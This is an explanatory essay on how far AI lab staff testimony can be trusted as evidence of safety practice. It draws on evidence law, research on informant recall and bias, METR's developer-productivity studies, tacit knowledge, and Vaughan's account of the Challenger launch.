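# How reliable is staff testimony as evidence about an AI lab's safety practices?

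## What is staff testimony, and what is it meant to show?

Staff testimony is anything a current or former employee of an AI lab says about the lab, whether to an auditor, a journalist, a court or the public. Frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before a lab releases a model, its employees test whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon, argue over what the results mean, and decide which safeguards to add. Almost all of this happens in private, so beyond the finished product and the documents the lab chooses to publish, outsiders rely on what current and former staff tell them.

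Staff testimony is mainly useful as evidence of safety practice, meaning what employees actually do to find and reduce risk, such as running a test before release. A policy document sets out what they ought to do, but it is poor evidence of whether they do it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of frontier labs, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview staff from several departments for this reason. They also expect interviews to reveal informal problems, such as a habit of cutting corners in one area, that are unlikely to be documented.

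An invented case makes the difficulties easier to see. A lab's policy requires a ten-day test of every new model's hacking ability before release. The lab releases a model, and a rumour spreads that staff cut the test short. Did they? Four people might know something:

- The engineer ran the test.
- The manager approved the release after reading a one-page summary of the results.
- The colleague works on another team and heard about the test from the engineer over lunch.
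- The former employee ran the same test on several earlier models, but left a month before this one.

### The forms it takes

How an engineer gives an account affects what a listener can do with it, even if the account itself is the same. An auditor can ask follow-up questions in an interview but not in a survey, which reaches far more people. A survey's questions also have to be on the right subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gives xAI some credit under "risk culture" for planning to survey its employees. But the line it quotes from xAI's policy is about employees' views on future AI developments, such as capability gains and benchmark results. An outsider would learn very little from the answers about how xAI handles risk.

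Staff testimony also includes internal reports. The same xAI policy lets employees report noncompliance anonymously within the company, but outsiders will normally learn of such a report only if the company, a regulator or a leaker shows it to them. Some employees go to journalists instead. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the news site Axios drew on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" for a November 2026 story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. That description doesn't specify which sources attended the meetings and which heard about them afterwards.

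In public statements, staff give their accounts under their own names. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when a researcher left the company in September 2026 with a warning about the whole industry, key staff still there publicly endorsed the view. An open letter is written by a few people and signed by many, so a signature is good evidence that the signer agrees with the wording but weak evidence of anything the signer saw. Sworn evidence is the most demanding form because the witness faces a penalty for lying and can be questioned by the other side's lawyer.

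All of these are personal accounts. A company representation, by contrast, is a statement that an employee writes or speaks on the company's behalf. *Progress Report* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an early example from AI. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer before the release of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading. OpenAI gave updated answers to a later questionnaire when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

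American civil procedure makes the same distinction. Under Rule 30(b)(6), one side in a lawsuit can name a company as the witness, and the company must then choose someone to speak for it. The American Bar Association warns corporate lawyers that this person's testimony binds the company. Bloomberg Law's *Are You the Person Most Knowledgeable About PMK Discovery?* describes the opposite situation, in which the person who knows most has left the company and their testimony does not bind it.

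A representation is useful because the company may be penalized for a false one, and because it can draw on what many employees know. But lawyers may have chosen its wording, and perhaps nobody who signed it saw what it describes. Suppose the invented lab had cut the testing its policy required from ten days to six in the week before release. It could then truthfully sign a statement that it "completed all required testing", and an auditor who read only that statement would not learn of the change, which the engineer could explain in a minute. Brundage and colleagues accept this limit in the lightest of their four proposed levels of audit, where auditors take representations largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice.

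### Four kinds of claim

An employee's reliability as a witness depends on what they are claiming. Claims about a lab's safety are of at least four kinds: that a particular event happened, that something is regular practice, that people share an attitude, and that some danger lies ahead. Each kind requires different knowledge.

"We stopped the test on day six" is a claim about a single event, so its value as testimony depends on whether the speaker was there. Under the committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, a witness must have had an opportunity to observe the event and must actually have observed it. The engineer meets both requirements. The manager meets them for the approval of the release and for the summary, but not for the test. The colleague observed only the lunch.

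"The safety team can delay a launch" is a claim about regular practice, so having been present once is not enough to support it. Montana's evidence code, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Habit; routine practice*, defines a routine practice as an organisation's "regular course of conduct" and allows a party to prove it with enough specific instances. For this claim, the former employee, who has watched several launches, may be a better witness than an engineer who has watched one. But if the safety team has never tried to delay a launch, no employee has seen whether it can, however confidently they answer.

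*Rule 406. Habit; Routine Practice* also lets a judge admit an organisation's routine as evidence of how it acted on a particular occasion. The former employee's statement that "we always ran the full ten days" therefore has some bearing on the disputed test, but it is weaker evidence here because the rumour is that this launch was an exception.

Staff can also testify about attitudes, as in "People here treat the tests as a formality". An employee can say this with authority about themselves, with fair confidence about their own team, and with hardly any confidence about a thousand people they have never met. Researchers who study industrial accidents distinguish between safety culture and safety climate. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) use the safety researcher Frank Guldenmund's definition of safety culture: the aspects of an organisation's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour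 "related to increasing or decreasing risk". These are the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when its rules conflict with its other goals. Safety climate is a narrower term for employees' shared perceptions of how much the organisation values safety, based on its policies, procedures and practices.

Researchers usually measure safety climate with a questionnaire, which yields what *Assessing the state of organizational safety* calls a "snapshot", while studying safety culture takes observation, interviews and a lot of time. Washburn, in *Measuring and Promoting Safety Culture*, likewise treats climate as perceptions at a particular time and culture as the more enduring quality. A lab might get a favorable survey result in a quiet month and still have a culture in which staff compromise on safety when a competitor announces a launch date. The word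 "shared" also matters, because one engineer's disgust isn't evidence of a shared view until others, asked separately, report something similar.

The last kind of claim is an opinion about future risk. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Nobody can have witnessed that outcome. An insider may well have seen unreleased models, in which case the opinion carries private information, but it is more useful to ask what the insider observed. Beyond that, the opinion is only as reliable as the speaker's forecasting skill, which access to a lab's computers does not confer. A calm researcher's claim that the next model will be fine is also a forecast and should be judged the same way.

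Real statements often mix these kinds of claim. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the Axios story, reports that staff feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. The fear is a forecast, but the accusation is about how managers behave now, so records and other witnesses could support or contradict it. Someone could easily be right about one and wrong about the other.

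### From event to evidence

*Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, distinguishes evidence that something happened from the fact that it happened. It also warns against the common mistake of taking a source's competence as a sign of credibility. An engineer can understand a test better than anyone else and still lie about it, while an honest colleague may know nothing about it.

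In *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe drew the path from words to facts as a triangle. The listener starts from what a person said or did, infers what that person believed, and then infers from the belief what happened. The first inference can be wrong if the person was ambiguous or insincere, and the second if their memory or perception was faulty.

Tribe's own example is about safety testing. Before the American nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, in 1971, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. The trip involved no claim about safety, but it is weaker evidence that the blast was safe than it appears. The chairman apparently wanted to calm public fears, so the trip may not have reflected a real belief, and even a sincere belief could have rested on data he had misread or forgotten. Similarly,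 a resignation can seem to be evidence that a lab is unsafe. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that the person's concerns are sincere, but it doesn't show that they understood the facts correctly.

For someone trying to learn about a lab, it helps to split the path more finely, into six links. In the invented case, each could fail like this:

1. The engineer has to have seen it. Perhaps the engineer went on leave on day six and assumed that the run ended there.
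2. The engineer has to have understood it. The run may have stopped because it crashed, and another team may have restarted it elsewhere.
3. The engineer has to remember it. A year later, this test may have blurred into the one before.
4. The engineer has to be willing to say it. Fear or loyalty can keep someone quiet, and a grudge can make someone say more than they know.
5. The auditor has to ask the right question. "Did you complete the test?" gets an honest yes if every item ran, even if each ran once instead of the planned fifty times.
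6. The auditor has to understand the answer. By "we cut it down" the engineer may mean that the team removed duplicate questions.

The second link deserves particular suspicion, because people tend to see what they expect. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything* (2016) sets out the evidence scholar David Schum's three attributes of a credible witness: veracity (whether witnesses believe what they say), observational sensitivity (how good a view they had) and objectivity. Objectivity, the one at issue here, is whether the belief came from what they observed or from what they expected or wanted. An engineer who already thinks management is reckless will see a stopped run as a deliberate decision, while one who trusts management will see it as a glitch.

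If each of the six links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). These figures are made up, and real links are not independent, but the whole chain is still less reliable than a single link. If any link breaks, the statement gives the listener no evidence that the test ended early, though it may have.

Hearsay adds links to the chain. When the colleague repeats the engineer's story, the listener has to worry about the colleague's memory and candour as well as the engineer's, and on the same made-up figures the chance that all twelve links hold falls to about 28 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that someone at the start of the chain must know directly. People seem to grasp fairly well that each retelling adds risk. In two studies with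 mock jurors, Sevier's *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (2015) found that they discounted flawed hearsay equally whether the flaw lay with the witness in court or with the original speaker, and discounted it more steeply as the layers increased. But those jurors could tell how many layers there were, which readers of an anonymously sourced news story often can't.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

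Suppose the disputed test really ran for six days, and an auditor asks ten employees how long it lasted. They answer five, seven, six, eight, four and so on. This is random error, meaning that people are off by a little in no particular direction, so their errors tend to cancel when the answers are averaged. If the answers are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred answers is about ten times as precise as a single answer.

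Suppose instead that all ten had read the launch announcement, which gave the planned ten days, and all ten answer "ten". They agree perfectly but are wrong by four days. This is systematic bias, an error that shifts everyone's answer in the same direction. Each answer is the truth plus a shared bias plus a personal error, and averaging removes only the personal error. Asking a hundred more people who read the same announcement would make the auditor surer of the wrong number. Specialists in measurement use "reliability" for consistency and "validity" for whether an answer captures what it should, while in everyday speech a reliable witness is one who gets it right. Testimony can be reliable in the specialist sense but not the everyday one when witnesses share a source, an employer or a reason to distort the truth.

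For the same reason, agreement between the engineer and the colleague adds little. The colleague's account comes from the engineer, so both accounts rest on a single observation. Corroboration means support from a source that does not depend on the same witness, such as a computer log of when the test started and stopped, or a second engineer who watched it end.

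## How accurately do people describe their own organisation?

An auditor who obtained the computer log for the disputed test could check the engineer's account against it. Social scientists have made similar comparisons for decades, mostly with people who had no safety record to defend, and have found their accounts less accurate than most people would guess. Accuracy depends a great deal on what the researcher asked about.

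### When researchers looked up the answer

In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984) reviewed the studies they knew of that tested people's reports about past events and behaviour. Three of the four had themselves run seven experiments on how accurately people report whom they communicate with. In one, deaf people in the Washington area who kept in touch by teletype ranked the members of their group by how often they communicated, and 25 of them then logged their messages for three weeks. The person they contacted most was in their top four only 52 per cent of the time. The researchers also studied ham radio operators, an office, a fraternity, a university department and an early email network. Across all seven data sets, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. Those who usually kept logs, such as the radio operators, did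 no better than those who didn't.

Other researchers asked about equally mundane facts. In the table below, the email figure comes from Brewer's *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks* (2000), and the rest come from Bernard and colleagues' review.

| Who answered | What they reported | Independent record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 scientists on an early email system | Whom they had communicated with | Computer log | On average they forgot 66 per cent of their contacts |
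| 354 British telephone customers keeping diaries | Calls made in two weeks | Monitoring at the exchange | 71 per cent landed in the right band (1–5 calls, 6–10 and so on) |
| 433 British government employees | Sick leave over four and a half months | Leave records | 266 were correct |
| People who had signed an Idaho petition a little over a year earlier | Whether they had signed | The petition | 56 per cent said they had |

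Bernard and colleagues concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". That is a rough average over very different mistakes, from a forgotten phone call to a wrong month, so it doesn't mean that half of what an engineer says about a safety test is false. Much of the material was also forgettable. In the health surveys they review, the seriousness of an event affected whether people reported it, and people probably remember a row over a launch date longer than a routine email. People are also more reliable about things that are common knowledge. When researchers asked community leaders in rural Mexico when electricity had arrived, the leaders agreed with one another and were right, but they agreed very little about what percentage of local people customarily ate eggs, which nobody had occasion to know.

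Most of these people were describing their own lives. Managers can also be very wrong about their firms, even though knowing the firm is part of the job. *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (Mezias and Starbuck, 2003) describes two attempts to measure how accurate they are. According to *How well do you know your company* (Vermeulen, 2008), Mezias and Starbuck started because they doubted earlier studies in which managers seemed to be wrong about their own businesses. They asked executives from many companies for their business unit's sales in the previous year, then looked up the real figures. The average error was about 476 per cent.

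A few wild answers can produce an average like that, and the errors were in fact very uneven. A slide of Starbuck's, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, gives a breakdown for executive MBA students:

- 35 per cent were off by less than 11 per cent.
- 35 per cent gave answers that were too low by 75 to 100 per cent.
- 24 per cent gave answers that were too high by 200 to 4,800 per cent.

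About a third of these managers were excellent witnesses and more than half were useless, and it is hard to tell from outside which are which. Experience didn't reduce the errors. Specialisation didn't either, according to Starbuck (2004) in *Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance*. People who were supposed to know a fact were no more likely to perceive it accurately than people who weren't. This is awkward for an auditor, who would naturally start by asking for the person responsible.

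The second attempt took place in a large company whose chief executive had declared quality improvement the top priority. Managers went on training courses and received quarterly quality reports, and 74 per cent expected large personal rewards if their division's quality improved. The company expressed quality in "sigma", a statistical measure of the error rate. By Vermeulen's account, seven managers in ten declined to estimate their own department's sigma, and those who tried were off by 715 per cent on average. When the researchers asked those who had answered what percentage of products had errors, almost seven in ten came within 50 per cent of the correct figure.

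That last result changes how the others should be interpreted, because it shows that the managers knew roughly how often things went wrong, just not in the company's official unit. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996) had already suggested that researchers' own methods may cause some of the error they observe. An engineer who gives a wildly wrong answer about a test's "coverage" may still know that the team skipped a third of the runs. To their credit, many of the managers said "I don't know". A survey that required a number would have replaced those honest answers with bad guesses.

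People may describe their organisation's past less accurately than current facts such as sales and error rates. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies and, two years later, to recall what those strategies had been. The later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones, which Golden had validated, in 58 per cent of cases. Strategy is central to a chief executive's job, so lack of access can't explain the errors.

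### Patterns and occasions

Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and thought the situation "not so dire". They considered retrospective reports workable if the measure used to collect them gives consistent enough answers.

Vague labels can make executives seem to contradict themselves even when they have forgotten nothing. Suppose an executive is asked on two occasions to choose one of four labels for the firm's strategy, and even someone with a perfect memory would pick the right one only 80 per cent of the time, with the wrong picks spread evenly over the other three. The chance that the two answers match is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)², or about 65 per cent, so the executive will seem to contradict the earlier answer about 35 per cent of the time.

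On the same assumptions, vagueness alone would produce Golden's 58 per cent disagreement only if executives chose the wrong label about four times in ten on each occasion. That is a high error rate, particularly for the earlier occasion, when Golden had validated the answers. Golden (1997) complained in a rejoinder, *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, that Miller and colleagues had not fully represented important aspects of the original research. Probably the vague question caused some of the disagreement and faulty memory or vanity caused the rest, but nobody has settled the proportions.

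Another group of critics accepted that people make mistakes and asked what kind. In *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy* (1987), Freeman, Romney and Freeman recorded who attended one session of a university colloquium series. A few days later, according to Brewer, they asked the attendees to list everyone present. People forgot many names, but the researchers could predict the pattern of errors from what psychologists know about how memory organises experience. Someone who comes every week has learned who usually attends and fills gaps in their memory of a particular week with those people, while a newcomer has no such knowledge to draw on. Freeman and colleagues therefore recommend the "best" informants for stable, long-run patterns and the "worst" ones for the details of a particular event.

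Research on social networks also finds that people tend to have a fairly good idea of the overall shape of their network, including who is popular, though they can be wrong about particular ties. Romney and Faust (1982), in *Predicting the Structure of a Communications Network from Recalled Data*, used different methods to reanalyse one of the groups that Bernard and colleagues had studied, and found that what people recalled corresponded closely to what observers had seen. Sun, Brashears and Smith (2021), in *Network Representation Capacity*, describe a small firm in which 12 of 21 managers were wrong more than half the time about whether a particular tie existed.

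A long-serving employee at an AI lab is a good source on how release testing normally goes, but a risky one on whether a particular test was cut short. Someone who has seen eight ten-day tests may sincerely remember the ninth as lasting ten days even if it ended early. A new hire who has seen only one test has fewer earlier tests to fill gaps in memory with, but may misunderstand what happened.

When people describe a single event, they are especially likely to get its date wrong. In *Telescoping is not time compression* (*Memory & Cognition*, 1989), psychologists tried to date colloquia from the previous two years, and their errors grew by 0.4 days for each day that had passed since the event. At that rate, an employee would misdate a meeting from a hundred days ago by about forty days. Nobody should rely on memory to settle whether a warning came before or after the decision to launch.

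Even people's accounts of usual patterns can be unreliable. Bernard and colleagues discuss work by the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder, who argued that people asked about behaviour often report what their culture has taught them goes together instead of recalling what they saw. In one experiment, researchers stopped people leaving restaurants that had waitresses but no waiters, and asked what the waiters and the waitresses had been wearing. The answers about the nonexistent waiters agreed much better than the answers about the waitresses. Staff who all say "we always run the full ten days" may likewise be remembering the policy instead of what happened.

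Statements about what an organisation would do, such as "We would stop the launch if the test went badly", are weaker still, because they needn't rest on any memory. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPierre travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. They ate at 184 restaurants without a refusal, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. LaPierre later wrote to the establishments they had visited to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92 per cent replied that they would not. The establishments had treated the couple better than their replies suggested, but the error could as easily run the other way.

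### Looking good, knowing the outcome, defending a choice

Anyone can forget details and fill in the gaps, but employees usually also have a stake in the answer, which can distort their accounts in at least three ways.

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to shade an answer towards what the listener will admire. American voting records allow a clean measurement of it, because most people think of voting as a duty. Of 1,417 people whom official records showed had registered and voted in 1976, only 27 (2 per cent) told interviewers they hadn't voted. Of 736 who had neither registered nor voted, 217 (29 per cent) claimed to have voted. Forgetting alone should produce mistakes in both directions, but nearly all of these went one way. In the sick-leave study in the table, 192 of the 205 employees who had taken no leave answered correctly, compared with 74 of the 228 who had taken some.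 This is weaker evidence of the bias, because it is easier to remember having taken no days off than to count them.

The answer that makes a staff member look good depends on who is asking. It may be that testing is thorough when the listener is an auditor invited by the company, and that testing is a sham when the listener is a friend who thinks AI companies are reckless or a journalist looking for a story. The bias can go either way, so a listener who corrects only the reassuring accounts will end up with a skewed view.

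*Hindsight* can distort people's memories even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. After a model causes an incident, an employee thinking back to the week before release may easily recall the warnings that fit the incident but forget the dozen about things that never happened. The employee then sincerely concludes that everyone knew. After an uneventful release, the same process can turn real worry into a memory that nobody was very concerned. Measuring the effect requires a record of what people expected before they learned the outcome, and none of the record checks above included one. The nearest evidence concerns remembered feelings in general. *On the "Remembrance of Things Past"* compares what a large sample of 18-year-olds said about their childhoods with data that researchers had collected on them since birth. Of seven kinds of information, which included injuries, changes of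 address and reading ability, the two sets agreed least about psychological states and family processes. Retrospective interviews are therefore poor evidence of how worried or comfortable staff were at the time.

*Self-justification* can distort testimony about a choice the speaker made. Someone who approved a release on thin evidence, for example, may find it painful to admit a mistake, remember the evidence as stronger than it was, and believe this after a few retellings. Golden suggests that the chief executives' errors may reflect either attempts to cast past behaviour in a positive light or faulty memory. The study's headline figure of 58 per cent doesn't separate the two, so it is at best an upper limit on their combined effect. Lab employees who stayed can justify their choice by remembering conditions as acceptable, and those who gave up a large salary to leave can justify theirs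 by remembering conditions as intolerable.

Even if nobody justified their choices, people who stay in a job would still differ from people who leave, because those who dislike it are more likely to go. Starbuck once edited a manuscript in which coal miners and garbage collectors reported high job satisfaction. The researchers had surveyed only people still in the job, and those who hated it and could leave had presumably left. A survey of a lab's current safety staff has the same flaw, while interviews with people who resigned leave out those who were content to stay.

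### Developers who thought they were faster

All these studies are old or concern other trades. A recent and unusually careful test involved software workers, although it measured productivity, not safety. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced developers working on their own open-source projects (METR 2026). The developers specified 246 tasks in advance, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools on each one, and recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers afterwards estimated that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

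The measurement was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. But even at the favourable end of that interval, belief and measurement were 22 percentage points apart. The developers were skilled, were judging their own recent work and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but they had nothing to compare that work with. A developer does each task once, with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Many safety claims require a similar guess. An engineer who says that a new review process has made releases much safer has to imagine how safe those releases would have been without it.

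The slowdown doesn't describe current tools. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures a poor guide, and probably an underestimate of the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, since they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding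 developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Developers told METR what had gone wrong with its experiment. They knew which tasks had been kept out because they had made those choices themselves, and the timing data couldn't have shown this. Developers had misjudged a speed-up by 40 percentage points, but they were useful witnesses when asked a plain question about a recent choice. Similarly, managers who couldn't give a sigma figure could say how many products had errors.

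Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the *value* they produced with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what they would produce without it, depending on which of three wordings the question used. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect, or their work may suit AI less well. METR weakly favours the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see public output from the work, it was confident that they were overstating the change.

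Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so these figures come from a self-selected group. METR still considers surveys worth running as a cheap complement to experiments. It recommends that AI companies put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded answers than individual staff. That is plausible for productivity researchers, but Mezias and Starbuck's results are a reason to check whether it is true of managers before relying on it.

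Frontier labs already run surveys like this on themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees over Slack about how AI affected their productivity. It published the results in the system card for its Mythos model, the lab's report on the model's abilities and risks. The surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each. A larger sample can't remove a bias that respondents share, and there are no measurements to check their answers against. METR knows of only one study that has collected both beliefs and experimental results from the same people, its own 2025 trial. METR also suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI and estimate how long those would have taken without it. An engineer who builds a dashboard in an hour could then truthfully report saving two days, even though nobody would have built the dashboard without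 AI.

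## What do staff know that they cannot easily put into words?

The people in those studies reported things that are easy to put into words, such as a sales figure or the length of a task. Much of what an experienced employee knows is harder to state. A tester at an AI lab may look at a set of results and feel that something is wrong, then find a day later that the test software had a fault. If a colleague asks how they knew, they may only be able to say that the numbers looked too clean.

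The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and pointed out that we can know more than we can tell. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a later definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi: "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An interviewer would like to know which of the two it is. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds, which Chicago Reference illustrates in its summary of Collins's book:

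- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, such as which of a lab's many automatic warnings everyone ignores. According to the business blog Commoncog, it also includes what people would rather not describe.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what the body can do without its owner being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by living in it. The rules of a language are an example, and so is knowing how to ride that bicycle through traffic.

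An interviewer can bring out relational knowledge with a good question. Somatic knowledge hardly matters in work done at a keyboard. Collective knowledge causes the most trouble, because an outsider can hear every word an employee says and still not know what those words mean at that lab.

### What the documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers to find out whether written knowledge is enough to build a bomb. Their 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the first attempt. By April 1943 the physics was understood well enough for Robert Serber to explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once someone had produced the plutonium. Before he became the laboratory's director,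 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems.

Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. It grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but mostly because the practical work was much harder than the physicists had expected. They had to learn, for example, how to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles. When they tried to work out how a shell of explosive would crush the core, their approach was too formal, and they got most of their intuitive grasp of the problem from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert on the motion of fluids. Some of this knowledge was tacit, but a good deal of it came from ordinary research that nobody had done yet, and the staff could write up the results.

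By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. But they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still couldn't calculate everything from basic physics, which one designer called "a very frustrating thing". So someone had to judge how far to trust the programs.

Staff who run a safety test at an AI lab can judge the result in ways the published score doesn't show. They may know, for example, that the model kept failing for a silly reason, and that another week's work would probably have doubled the score. But a listener can't easily check a hunch, whether it is "this model is fine" or "this model frightens me". A hunch deserves more weight when it comes from someone whose earlier hunches about test results turned out to be right.

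### Reasons that sound right

Employees can also talk fluently about things they know less well than they think, including their own reasons. The standard work on this is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In their best-known experiment, they ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

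Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a choice often rely on a plausible theory of what would cause such a choice, without looking inward at all. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a particular descriptive passage. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but most of those who had read it thought it had increased the scene's effect. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted that it would have increased the effect on them too, so the first group's reports were no more accurate than these predictions.

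A manager who approved a release might cite reassuring test results as the reason because such results ought to persuade a manager. If a colleague who wasn't involved would give the same explanation, the manager's adds little.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which ones these would be. Choosing stockings is also a trivial decision. Under their theory, people correctly identify the cause of a decision when it is both noticeable and plausible, so a manager who approved a release because the chief executive ordered it will know that. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings experiment, objects that the usual reading confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This distinction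 may defend introspection, but it is little help to an auditor, who usually wants to know the cause and asks months later.

The organisational scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described a similar gap between how people say they behave at work and how they actually behave. In their terms, a person's *espoused theory* is the set of principles they state, and their *theory-in-use* is the set that would explain what they do. A head of safety may say that anyone can halt a launch, yet respond to each objection in a meeting by thanking the objector and moving to the next item. The head of safety needn't be lying, because people are often unaware of the difference. Colleagues who attended the meetings are better placed to notice it.

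### The Challenger launch

Whole organisations can also stop noticing what they are doing. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The rubber-like O-rings in a booster rocket's joints had failed to seal in the cold, and hot gas burned through them. A presidential commission found that O-rings had been damaged on shuttle flights for years. It also found that the contractor's engineers had warned about the cold during a teleconference the night before the launch, and that NASA's managers had gone ahead anyway.

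The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct to put in a book, and the Challenger accident seemed to be one. Vaughan recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that the commission's 250-page summary volume described a punishing schedule, listed broken rules and reproduced memos from worried engineers. It suggested that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to launch on time.

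Thirteen months into the project, Vaughan checked the three most controversial rule violations against NASA's written procedures. In all three cases the managers had followed the rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and started again, with access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and to transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the interviewees had never testified before the commission. In 1992 she also interviewed the five key NASA managers, initially for four to eight hours each. She had waited six years because she thought they would only repeat themselves unless she knew enough to ask something new.

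Much of what had looked like evidence of recklessness turned out to be NASA's ordinary working language. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan describes reading an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager and realising that the commission hadn't understood the manager's terms. Her 2004 article gives several examples:

| Words in the record | How the commission took them | What Vaughan found |
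|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable risk", on booster charts | Managers were playing "Russian roulette", as the physicist Richard Feynman put it | A standard phrase for the risk that remained after engineers had done the required analysis. It appeared on charts for other shuttle parts too |
| Managers "waived" a launch constraint | They ignored a rule that should have stopped the flight | They completed an extra review and signed a document allowing an exception |
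| "Unacceptable", in a 1977 memo | A NASA technician rejected the booster design | The technician had written that making "no change" was unacceptable, listed possible fixes, and later helped to carry them out |
| "Catastrophe", in a 1985 memo | A contractor engineer gave a desperate warning | An official category for the effects of a failure, which also covered hundreds of other parts |

The last row is the most debatable. An official category can still carry a real warning, and Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who wrote that memo, went on to oppose the launch more vigorously than any of the contractor's other engineers. But in the transcripts, people at NASA used euphemisms such as "a long day" or "a bad day" when they wanted to tell each other they were worried. An outsider searching the files for alarming words would have picked out the routine ones and missed the euphemisms.

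The commission's choice of witnesses also shaped its account. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those in favour. This made the teleconference look like a contest between cautious engineers and ruthless managers. The fuller record showed that the two groups had repeatedly agreed before earlier launches that the boosters were safe enough to fly. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

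Vaughan calls what had happened the *normalisation of deviance*. After a flight, engineers would find damage to an O-ring and treat it as a possible danger. They would analyse it, conclude that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and classify the risk as acceptable. The next flight would come back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis and set a precedent. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Cost and schedule pressure influenced these decisions, but the people involved saw such compromises as a normal part of engineering. Vaughan concludes that the launch was a terrible mistake made by people who were conforming to the rules.

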